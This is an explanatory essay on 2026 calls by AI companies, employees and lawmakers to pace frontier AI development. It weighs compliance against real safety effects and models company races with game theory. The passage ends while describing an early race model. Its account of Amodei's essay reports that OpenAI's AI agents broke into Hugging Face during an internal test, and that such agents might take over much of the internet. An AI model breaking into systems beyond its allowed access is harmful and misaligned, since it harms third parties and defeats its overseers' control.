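# Calls for collaboration on frontier technologies and whether they improve safety

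## What calls for collaboration ask for, and what counts as a safety outcome

On 12 September 2026 the leaders of four rival artificial intelligence (AI) companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, publicly endorsed slower development of their models (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In theory, any of the companies could have slowed down alone, but their leaders' plans relied on cooperation between the companies and, to some extent, on government regulation, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

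Statements like these, which publicly ask companies, researchers or governments to work together on a technology, are calls for collaboration. Company leaders and their staff make many of them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. The signatories appeal to the government because each company and each country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

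People usually justify calls for collaboration on frontier technologies on safety grounds. When a call leads to anything, the result tends to be a signed document, a meeting, a new institute or a published test. It is harder to determine whether accidents and attacks then become rarer, which is a separate question.

### Who takes part

Most calls for collaboration on AI centre on frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies hold most of the relevant information and are the ones that would have to change what they do.

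Academic researchers help to decide which safety problems deserve work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference where AI scientists from several parts of the world met to agree on a research agenda. Outside evaluators test a company's models or practices without being part of the company. METR is one of the best known. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, gives it as an example of a group that should have continuing access to AI companies, similar to an employee's. His essay directly prompted the September statements.

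Governments take part as regulators and testers. Several have set up institutes that examine AI models, and these institutes cooperate with each other. In 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to share information, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Civil society groups mostly monitor and grade companies. The non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index that scores companies partly on how openly they share information about risks and incidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces this part of the index.

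### Five forms of collaboration

In information sharing, participants tell one another about accidents, near misses, weaknesses in their systems and defences that worked. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that AI companies and governments could borrow arrangements from other high-risk sectors, such as a centre that collects reports and passes them on. The hope is that companies will learn from one another's failures and avoid repeating them.

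Pooling research means working together on the same safety problems, or jointly paying for the work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several arrangements, including one in which a large company lends computing power to a smaller one that could not otherwise afford thorough tests. Competitors have some reason to do this. The *Singapore Consensus* points to "areas of mutual interest", where a developer would gain from sharing research results widely, even with rivals.

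Companies can test one another's models for dangerous behaviour. Felstead supports this, arguing that every laboratory has blind spots and that a rival's staff are unlikely to have quite the same ones. Outside evaluators and government institutes can also do this testing, with different skills and different interests in the result.

A shared commitment is a promise that several companies make together, usually without legal force. One commitment that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and other risks (quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed another voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, on internal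 controls, audits and board oversight. An agreement to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold would also be a shared commitment, but companies would have to give up much more to keep it.

Finally, an industry can set up a self-regulatory body, which it runs or funds and which sets rules for its members. The AI industry has no full example. The Frontier Model Forum, the association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, comes closest, but Felstead describes it as mainly helping members coordinate on broad principles, speak jointly on policy and share some information. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes instead that the government require AI companies to carry insurance, and that the insurer become the central body through which the industry polices itself.

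Many proposals mix these forms. For example, the evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company would test models, report incidents and check whether the company keeps its commitments. The forms differ in how much they constrain a company. A company is free to ignore what it learns from shared information and pooled research, but a commitment to delay a dangerous model, or a rule from an industry body, restricts what it may do and can cost it money.

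### From a call to less harm

A call can make a technology safer if it leads to an agreement, the parties comply, compliance changes their practice, and the changed practice reduces harm. Complying means doing what the agreement requires, whether or not this makes anything safer. Any of these steps can succeed and the next one still fail.

A call for collaboration can succeed without leading to an agreement. Suppose that a group of hospitals calls on four AI companies to test every new model for its ability to break into hospital computer networks, and to hold back any model that does this well until they have repaired it. The call succeeds when all four chief executives endorse it on the same day, but their staff then cannot agree on what counts as a test, and nobody signs anything.

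Suppose instead that all four companies sign, but two fail to comply, skipping the test when a competitor's launch is a week away. Or suppose all four comply by running every test on time, but they had already been doing so for a year, so the agreement hasn't changed their practice. Finally, suppose the agreement does change practice, and the companies hold back two models for repairs they would otherwise have skipped. The attackers switch to a model from a fifth company, which never signed, and the hospitals suffer as many break-ins as they would have without the agreement.

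The gap between compliance and changed practice is the easiest to overlook, because a kept promise looks like a success. Scholars of international law have studied this gap for decades. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) gives the example of the whaling treaties, which for most of their history set total quotas at roughly the number of whales the industry wanted to catch. Official figures showed nearly perfect compliance, although evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its own. The treaties had almost no effect on whaling because they required so little.

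This is a general hazard of agreements whose parties write the terms. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate it with the example of a school board member who counts the wrong notes at school concerts, finds that orchestras that rehearse little make no more mistakes than those that rehearse a lot, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to negotiate, and they seldom spend years on one they expect to break. Voluntary commitments between companies are similar because they bind only the companies that agreed to the wording, whereas a legislature can impose a rule on a company that never agreed to it.

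Downs and colleagues therefore measure the "depth of cooperation", meaning how far an agreement requires its parties to depart from what they would have done without it. As a rough baseline, they suggest using either behaviour at the time of signing or the earlier year-to-year trend projected forward. For the four AI companies, the first baseline would be the number that already ran the hospital test on the day they signed, and the second would be the number on course to start.

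Low compliance can also mislead, because a rule that is often broken may still change behavior. Raustiala observes that most drivers exceed the speed limit, yet limits appear to slow traffic. Los Angeles failed for decades to meet federal air quality standards, but the number of days it exceeded the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. Other causes may have contributed, but few people would say the law played no part. A demanding commitment that companies only partly keep may therefore do more good than an easy one they keep fully, so a record of compliance means little unless we know how much the commitment required.

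### Safety outcomes and governance benefits

A safety outcome is a reduction in harm, or in the measured risk of harm, that would not have happened without the collaboration. A governance benefit is an improvement in how people oversee a technology, such as a new standard, a disclosure or a law. A governance benefit may or may not reduce harm.

The 2023 White House commitments included a promise to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Joining such a forum keeps the promise and is a governance benefit, as is any good standard the forum writes. A safety outcome occurs only when the standard changes how companies build or release models, and that change reduces the number of people harmed or the risk of harm.

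Governance benefits can be worth having for their own sake, but they are not themselves reductions in harm. A disclosure lets legislators and journalists question a company about its conduct, and a testing institute builds skills that a government may badly need later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this distinction when it assesses the frameworks in which AI companies set out how they will manage severe risks. It describes them as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management now in use inside companies, but rates their effectiveness as uncertain because it depends heavily on how each company applies its framework.

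Most of the difficulty in the definition comes from the words "would not have happened without the collaboration". Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement (the counterfactual), so an analyst has to estimate it and compare the estimate with what did happen. Two possible histories of the hospital agreement, with invented figures, show how much the conclusion depends on the estimate.

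| What else was going on | Break-ins, year before | Break-ins, year after | Estimate for year after, without agreement | Visible change | Safety outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals were replacing old software | 400 | 300 | 320 | 100 fewer | 20 fewer |
| Attackers' tools were improving | 400 | 400 | 600 | none | 200 fewer |

One agreement did ten times as much good as the other, although the first seems to have achieved nothing and the second seems to have cut break-ins by a quarter.

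Events sometimes provide a comparison that makes a rule's effect easier to estimate. In the 1990s Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. Raustiala reports that the share of motorists above 80 miles per hour then rose from 2 to 5 per cent within months, most of them visitors from other states. The old limit had evidently restrained a small group of fast drivers and made little difference to everyone else. Comparisons this clear are rare, and they are especially hard to find in AI. There are few frontier developers, and when most of them sign the same document in the same week, hardly any similar companies are left to compare them with.

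### Two opposite reasons for doubt

A visible success may have happened without the agreement. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their economies had collapsed, which reduced pollution. Raustiala calls this compliance coincidental and says the treaties had no effect there. Similarly, an AI company that tightens its security after signing a commitment may be responding to a customer, a lawsuit or a recent break-in.

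The same test applies to people who credit themselves with a success. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to the September essay, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can set an example that others follow, and so reduce the overall risk from AI below what it would be if the company did not exist. This is a counterfactual claim by an interested party. Amodei's support for it is that rivals adopt a practice once job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. That would be evidence that companies changed their practices, but not that harm fell. Amodei also concedes that a company at the front accelerates the whole field. Any estimate of the company's effect on safety would have to subtract the risk this adds.

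The opposite difficulty is that when precautions work, little goes wrong, and people may conclude that the danger was never serious. In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested that AI should measure success as airlines do, by how long they have gone without a crash. Airlines can use that measure because they make an enormous number of flights and have a long record of past crashes to compare with. For a rare catastrophe, a period without one is much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that an agreement cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 90 per cent with the agreement and about 60 per cent without it, so ten such years would be only weak evidence that the agreement had worked.

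This is why a safety outcome can include a fall in measured risk. Near misses, and dangerous behaviour that testers find before release, are far more common than disasters, so a change in their frequency shows up sooner. These figures need careful interpretation, because a company that starts looking harder for near misses will at first report more of them. They also need a baseline from before the agreement, which is mostly missing in AI. According to *AI Security Priorities*, organisations still share the lessons of their failures inconsistently or not at all.

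## Reading a call: who would have to do what, and by when

A reader can judge a call by its wording long before anyone can measure whether harm fell. For a first reading, it is enough to ask who must act, what they must do, on what condition, by what date, who checks, and what the people making the call would give up.

### Why the answers matter

The first question is who must act, because callers control only their own conduct. If a chief executive makes a promise on the company's behalf, staff and journalists can find out within months whether the company kept it. If the same person asks "the industry" or "governments" to act, the outcome depends on people who may have good reasons to refuse. For each call, it helps to list separately what the caller promised and what the caller asked of others. News coverage tends to merge the two, so a company said to "back a slowdown" may only have said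 it would like somebody to organise one.

The action should be something an outsider could recognise, such as a company giving an outside team desks and laptops, because nobody can ever show that a company failed to "take safety more seriously". A date also helps outsiders check, because without one there is no day on which the promise is broken.

Conditions can strengthen or weaken a promise. If a company promises to delay any model that fails a particular test, its staff know exactly when to act. But if every company promises to slow down if its competitors do, they can all wait for one another and keep their promises without slowing down. In June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic said that a conditional pause would need the agreement of several well-resourced developers and rules on what starts the pause, what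 ends it and who oversees it.

Someone outside the company also has to check whether it complies. A company that judges its own compliance will usually give itself the benefit of the doubt, even when its staff are honest, because they know they mean well.

Finally, if people can make a call without giving up or risking anything, it is as attractive to those who don't intend to act as to those who do, so it reveals little about their intentions. They might give up money or time, or risk their careers or the publication of embarrassing findings by outsiders. This criterion comes from reasoning about incentives and hasn't been tested, but it separates four prominent calls from 2026 quite clearly.

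### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, asks only the US government for pacing tools. The commentator Mowshowitz, who reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories want to prepare for future coordination and are not asking anyone to change the pace now. The signatories write that society "may need the option to buy time", but do not say what would show that it was time to use that option. They set no date, name nobody to check progress and promise nothing themselves.

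The vagueness helped to attract signatures. Mowshowitz thinks the drafters said about as much as they could without losing important names. The wording seems to cover a lot of disagreement, judging by comments from OpenAI staff who signed. Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another signatory, who posts as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping". Both could sign because they wanted the option to exist. If the government built the tools, the signatories would probably disagree about when to use them.

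Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, criticised the statement for playing down the danger. Soares, quoted by Mowshowitz, called "may need" evasive but accepted that such phrases are the usual compromise to get people to sign.

The risk of signing is harder to judge. Of the 1,134 people on the list on the first day, 267 were anonymous, which suggests that some feared trouble at work or unwelcome attention. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so their employees were hardly defying them by signing. The signatories included Amodei and, as Fortune (2026) reported, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz cites a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2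 per cent of Google's.

The request gained a supporter in Congress on 4 August, when Gottheimer (2026) endorsed it in *STATEMENT: Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition*. The president, whose support would matter more, told the United Nations (UN) on 22 September that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The White House did take steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. A hotline would help governments hear about accidents, but they could not use it to pace AI development.

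### Amodei's September essay

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* is a longer and more complicated call, because the answers to almost every question differ between its three steps. Amodei gives two reasons for writing it. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as companies used it to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

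In the first step, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, Amodei's term for outside evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic promised to do this "now", whatever its rivals did, and Amodei called on governments to make the others follow. In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. He says part of this would need government support for legal reasons. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones where possible. The second and third steps have no dates.

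Only the first step is therefore a full promise. It names who must act, describes something visible, has no condition attached and provides for checking. It also exposes Anthropic to public criticism from people inside its own offices, because the evaluators there would have the right to publish what they found, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

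But admitting evaluators does not itself slow development. Evaluators can report whether a company is pacing its work, but in September Anthropic had not said how much it would slow down. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". ABC News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models within about a week of their leaders' calls. These releases did not break a promise, because neither company had promised to hold back a release.

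The third step could mean any of several international agreements. According to ABC News, the ones Amodei considered possible start with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping to make biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. The easiest agreement to reach would do the least to slow development, so a reader who later hears that governments have "agreed to Amodei's third step" would need to know which one they mean.

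### Altman's reply and his address to the Security Council

On 12 September Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing, said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, and promised details soon. Two days later he added a step that he said OpenAI could begin without waiting for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law. According to *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down* (Constantin, 2026), the company now writes a safety case before any training run that it expects to "significantly increase capability". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose.

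This promise is better than general support for a slowdown because it applies to an identifiable event, the start of a large training run. Its weakness is that OpenAI writes the safety case and, judging by Altman's post, also decides whether it is good enough. The embedded evaluators might fix this, depending on details Altman had not yet given.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reported that Altman addressed the Council on 23 September and asked for common standards on testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. OpenAI had published a proposal for such standards the day before. Altman also asked for quick reporting of incidents and secure channels between governments, technical experts and infrastructure operators. He addressed these requests to governments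 and set no deadlines.

Altman's promises that day were looser. He said "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past" and that OpenAI would do so again. He did not say when, for how long or in response to what, so almost any later delay could count as keeping this promise, including one the company would have made anyway. He also told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Taken literally, that would forbid training any model that could conceivably cause a disaster. But he proposed a lower standard, which was that companies should make a strong case that a model will stay under human control. He did not say who would judge that case.

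Altman had accepted one substantial cost. In September, OpenAI said it would hold off on selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, according to ABC News. OpenAI may have had other reasons to postpone the sale, but this was a concrete decision that outsiders could observe, unlike the promise to slow down at some point.

### The state lawmakers' letter

On 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They want the companies to negotiate the framework jointly and third parties to be able to verify it independently.

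The letter gives clear answers to more of the questions than the employees' statement does. It specifies who must act, what they must produce and when they must start, and it requires independent checking. But the companies are to work together until progress on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) and safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of the race for capability, and there is no common scale for comparing the two. Companies that wanted to speed up again could argue that they had met the condition, and others could deny it.

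The legislators promised nothing in return, and a company that ignored the letter risked no new loss. They appealed to the companies' "moral responsibility" and wrote that the framework was no replacement for state, federal or international action. They could have said what they would propose if the companies did not agree by some date, since they sponsored what they describe as the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety.

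| | *Pacing the Frontier* | Amodei's September essay | Altman's September statements | State lawmakers' letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised by the caller | Nothing | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI; safety cases before major training runs; unspecified slowdowns | Nothing |
| Asked of others | An international effort to develop pacing tools | Evaluators at other companies; common standards and speed limits; international agreements | International standards; fast incident reporting; secure channels | A jointly negotiated pacing framework |
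| Who must act | US government | Anthropic, its rivals, and governments | OpenAI and governments | All frontier developers |
| Condition | None for building tools; none stated for using them | None for Anthropic's evaluators; later steps need others to agree | OpenAI judges when to slow down | Continues until safety progress outpaces capability |
| Date | None | "Now" for evaluators; none for later steps | Safety cases already begun; otherwise none | "Immediately" |
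| Who checks | Nobody named | Embedded evaluators | Embedded evaluators, details to follow | Third parties, not named |
| Cost to the caller | Possible trouble at work | Outsiders may publish failures | Similar exposure; a postponed share sale | Very little |

Most of the entries under "asked of others" involve someone who was waiting for, or opposed to, someone else. The employees wanted the US government to lead, but the president rejected global regulation. The lawmakers wanted the companies to agree among themselves immediately because government was too slow, while Amodei thought the companies could not fully do so without government help. Only the promises about evaluators and safety cases did not depend on anyone else.

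### Two earlier appeals

The same questions help explain what happened to two earlier and more famous appeals, both published by the Future of Life Institute. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March, asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be verifiable and include all key developers, and governments were to impose it if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly.

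This was more precise than anything in the 2026 calls, since it gave an action, a threshold, a starting time and a minimum length. Yet no major developer announced such a pause. That April, Altman said OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, so the company may for a while have done roughly what the letter called for without agreeing to it. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company in July and released its first model in November. Within a year, Google and Anthropic had both released models they presented as better than GPT-4. Governments obtained voluntary commitments and held an international summit on AI safety in Britain, but imposed no moratorium.

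The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition was to last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement gave no method for deciding when either condition was met. It also named no government or agency to impose the ban and set no date for imposing it.

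A year later, the United States had no such ban and the leading companies were still developing more capable models, but the public argument had shifted. In September 2026, the Security Council held what Stanciuc describes as its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and the heads of rival companies were calling for slower development.

The earlier appeals probably deserve little credit for that change. Amodei attributes his own change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in. He mentions the 2023 idea of a pause only to say that it made little sense at the time, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Open letters may have made the idea of a slowdown more familiar, but that effect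 is difficult to measure.

The comparison also suggests that it matters who makes a call, not only how precise it is. The 2023 signatories asked for something clear, but most of them did not run the companies that would have had to do it. Amodei's promise of evaluators was narrower, and it came from someone who could order it. Six appeals are far too few to establish a rule, but when a document contains both a demanding request and a modest promise, the promise will probably be fulfilled first.

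### How leaders describe cooperation

Company leaders explain why they need to cooperate in a few recurring ways, and each explanation tends to excuse as well as encourage.

Appeals to shared responsibility can spread the duty so widely that no particular company has to do anything. Amodei told the Security Council that "managing these risks is ultimately bigger than any one company". This is true of some risks, since one careful developer can't stop another from releasing a dangerous model. He partly avoided the problem by saying in the same address that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary regardless, but he left Anthropic to decide how much was necessary.

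A second is that competition forces everyone to keep going. The employees cited this "intense competitive pressure" as their reason for turning to government. Anthropic had gone further in June, saying that a company that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to the others. Altman disagreed in part at the UN, saying that beating other companies was no reason for rash decisions, "nor do we believe we are locked in a race" that would prevent OpenAI from slowing down. If he is right, companies have less excuse to wait until everyone agrees.

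Rivalry with China limits how far some of these leaders will go. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," Amodei wrote in November, as one of his reasons for opposing a full stop. Rivalry can also be a reason to talk. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quoted Altman as saying that competing countries had come together before in the face of a powerful new technology and should do so again. A reader can check which conclusion a speaker draws. Someone who says that cooperation with China is essential and that no slowdown is safe without it has made the slowdown depend on a condition that may never be met.

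The last is benefit to science and medicine. Amodei's September essay opens with the hope that "AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". If that is right, a slowdown would mean more deaths from disease, and anyone arguing honestly for pacing has to address this. The hope also makes development sound like a shared good, which shifts the question from whether to proceed to how fast.

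### Whether the calls serve the callers

Critics suspect that companies make these calls for their own advantage. Some of them suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that favor it over the public. Large AI companies might, for example, welcome expensive testing requirements that smaller rivals could not afford. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss safety without legal risk, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call that request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

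Another version concerns publicity, because a company that warns that its product could soon be dangerously powerful is also advertising its power. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that sceptics of Anthropic's June warnings saw a possible business strategy of drawing regulators' attention to the frontier while continuing to race towards it. One of them, the computer scientist Mark Riedl, said the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". At the Security Council, Amodei combined the warning with something close to a sales pitch when he said "we believe we have the best track record in the industry" for preventing the risks.

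The timing of Amodei's essays encourages suspicion. When the first appeared in September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading towards potentially record-breaking share offerings. He published the sequel on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. Some of what the calls ask for fits badly with those charges. Altman told the Security Council that international standards should not lock in the established companies and should work for developers who publish their models openly. The law Amodei proposed in November would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and he wanted states to remain free to pass stricter ones. An industry trying to protect itself would more naturally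 ask for one mild national rule that covered everybody. People who sell no AI models, including the state lawmakers, have also asked for much the same things.

The more persuasive reply is that some callers made sacrifices. OpenAI postponed its share offering, and Anthropic later delayed its next model. This evidence is useful but mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that in other cases it had little choice. Restraint may not even hurt a company financially. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news of its new limits. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to automatically accept a company's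 own estimate of what it gave up.

Even a call made for selfish reasons can do good. A company may support inspections because it expects to pass and hopes its rivals will fail, and the inspectors may still find faults that would have hurt people. The charge of self-interest is a good reason to examine closely what a proposal would do to competitors, and to discount promises that nobody can check, but it doesn't show whether the proposal would make AI safer.

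### What Anthropic had done by the end of November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* allows a first check on the September promises, eleven weeks after Amodei made them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, so the one firm promise in the original essay was under way, although beginning this work is much less than giving evaluators the full access he described. He had also said that Anthropic would redouble its work on safety and alignment. According to Parekh's summary, dozens of technical staff had moved to that work from capabilities teams, and more than 100 others were moving.

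Anthropic also announced restraints that it had not promised in September. It delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of building a model) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did this mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research into making future models more capable, though safety and security research could continue.

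These steps go beyond anything in the September essay, and they answer the six questions better. Each has a named actor and an action that embedded evaluators could verify, and two include numbers. But the evidence so far that they are happening comes from Anthropic, and Parekh notes that Amodei describes them as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in September he had argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year and a seventeenth of two. The delay also applies only to Anthropic's model, so the frontier as a whole slows only if Anthropic would have been ahead or if its rivals wait too.

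The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer control its AI. Waiting 14 days each time would postpone that point by 84 days. He admits that six is a guess, but even with twelve generations the total delay would be less than half a year.

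The steps that depended on others had progressed less. Amodei notes that the White House accord on "super intelligence", signed in September, advocated something similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. He was still asking for legislation to limit the speed of development, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic's own wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long. Häggström complains that Amodei considers the longer wait desirable but will not adopt it without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same.

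## Checking whether companies have reason to keep an agreement

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was very hard to make an agreement to slow down enforceable. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard when both men say they want it.

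A simple game shows how two companies can both prefer caution and still race. It also shows what an agreement would have to change.

### Two cautious companies in a race

Suppose companies A and B each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how much each company values each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B slows | B races |
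|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies would rather slow together than race together. But if B slows, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to AI companies in July 2026. Even if both chief executives sincerely sign a call for restraint, each company still does better by racing if the payoffs stay the same.

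Only the order of the numbers matters, and people disagree about the order. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence, sets out a similar table and then disputes it, arguing that racing is not in an actor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. The order can also change with events. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training, which a company with the payoffs above would never do alone.

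### Changing one condition at a time

Suppose the two companies sign an agreement to slow down. If a company breaks it, an inspector catches the breach with probability *p*, and the company then incurs a penalty *F*. Racing while the other company slows is now worth 5 − *pF* on average, so slowing is at least as good when *pF* is 2 or more. If the inspector catches half of all breaches, the penalty has to be at least 4. If the inspector catches one in ten, it has to be at least 20, which is ten times what the company gains by cheating.

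A large enough penalty makes slowing down the better choice whatever the other company does, provided the penalty still applies after the other company has cheated. If the agreement lapses after one breach, a company's best response to a racing competitor is still to race, so each needs some confidence that the other will comply before it slows down.

Companies that face the same choice repeatedly can hold each other to an agreement without an inspector's fine. Suppose each company slows down until the other races, and then races in every later round. Let *d* be the weight a company puts on the next round compared with this one. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*). Breaking it brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Both are worth 6 when *d* is 0.5, and keeping the agreement is worth more when *d* is higher. At 0.8, keeping it is worth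 15 and breaking it is worth 9.

This weight depends on how patient a company is and how likely it thinks it is that there will be a next round worth playing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody will gain so large a lead in this round that rivals can no longer catch up or retaliate. Its weight on the next round is then at most 0.4, however patient it is, and the threat of future racing no longer deters it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) likewise warns that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once. The forecasts that lead executives to call for pacing may therefore also make it harder for them to rely on one another's promises.

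Slow detection has a similar effect. If a breach goes unnoticed for one extra round, the cheat collects 5 twice before the punishment starts, and the weight needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

The last variation removes the penalty and the later rounds, and reduces the value of racing alone from 5 to 2. A company might value racing alone this low if it thought that winning would probably lead to a disaster that destroyed the winner too. Each company now does best to slow if the other slows, but still does best to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Companies can keep the agreement without a penalty if each is confident enough that the other will slow. With these numbers, slowing is at least as good as racing for a company that thinks there is at least a 50 per cent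 chance that the other will slow.

Hassabis and Amodei said at the Forum that they would prefer to stop if everybody else did, which describes a stag hunt. That is weak evidence about what they would do, because an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to say the same. In *Racing to Ruin*'s model, the level of danger determines which game the firms are in. When the risk is low compared with the profit from further development, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, the firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

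Assurance can still fail in that model if a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium (a set of choices that no firm can improve on by changing only its own) in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Shortening the delay does not always help at first, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop before stopping itself.

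### What formal models of AI races add

An early model, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives a reason to be cautious about openness. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins, and the probability that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its precaution. The model also includes "enmity", or how much a team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

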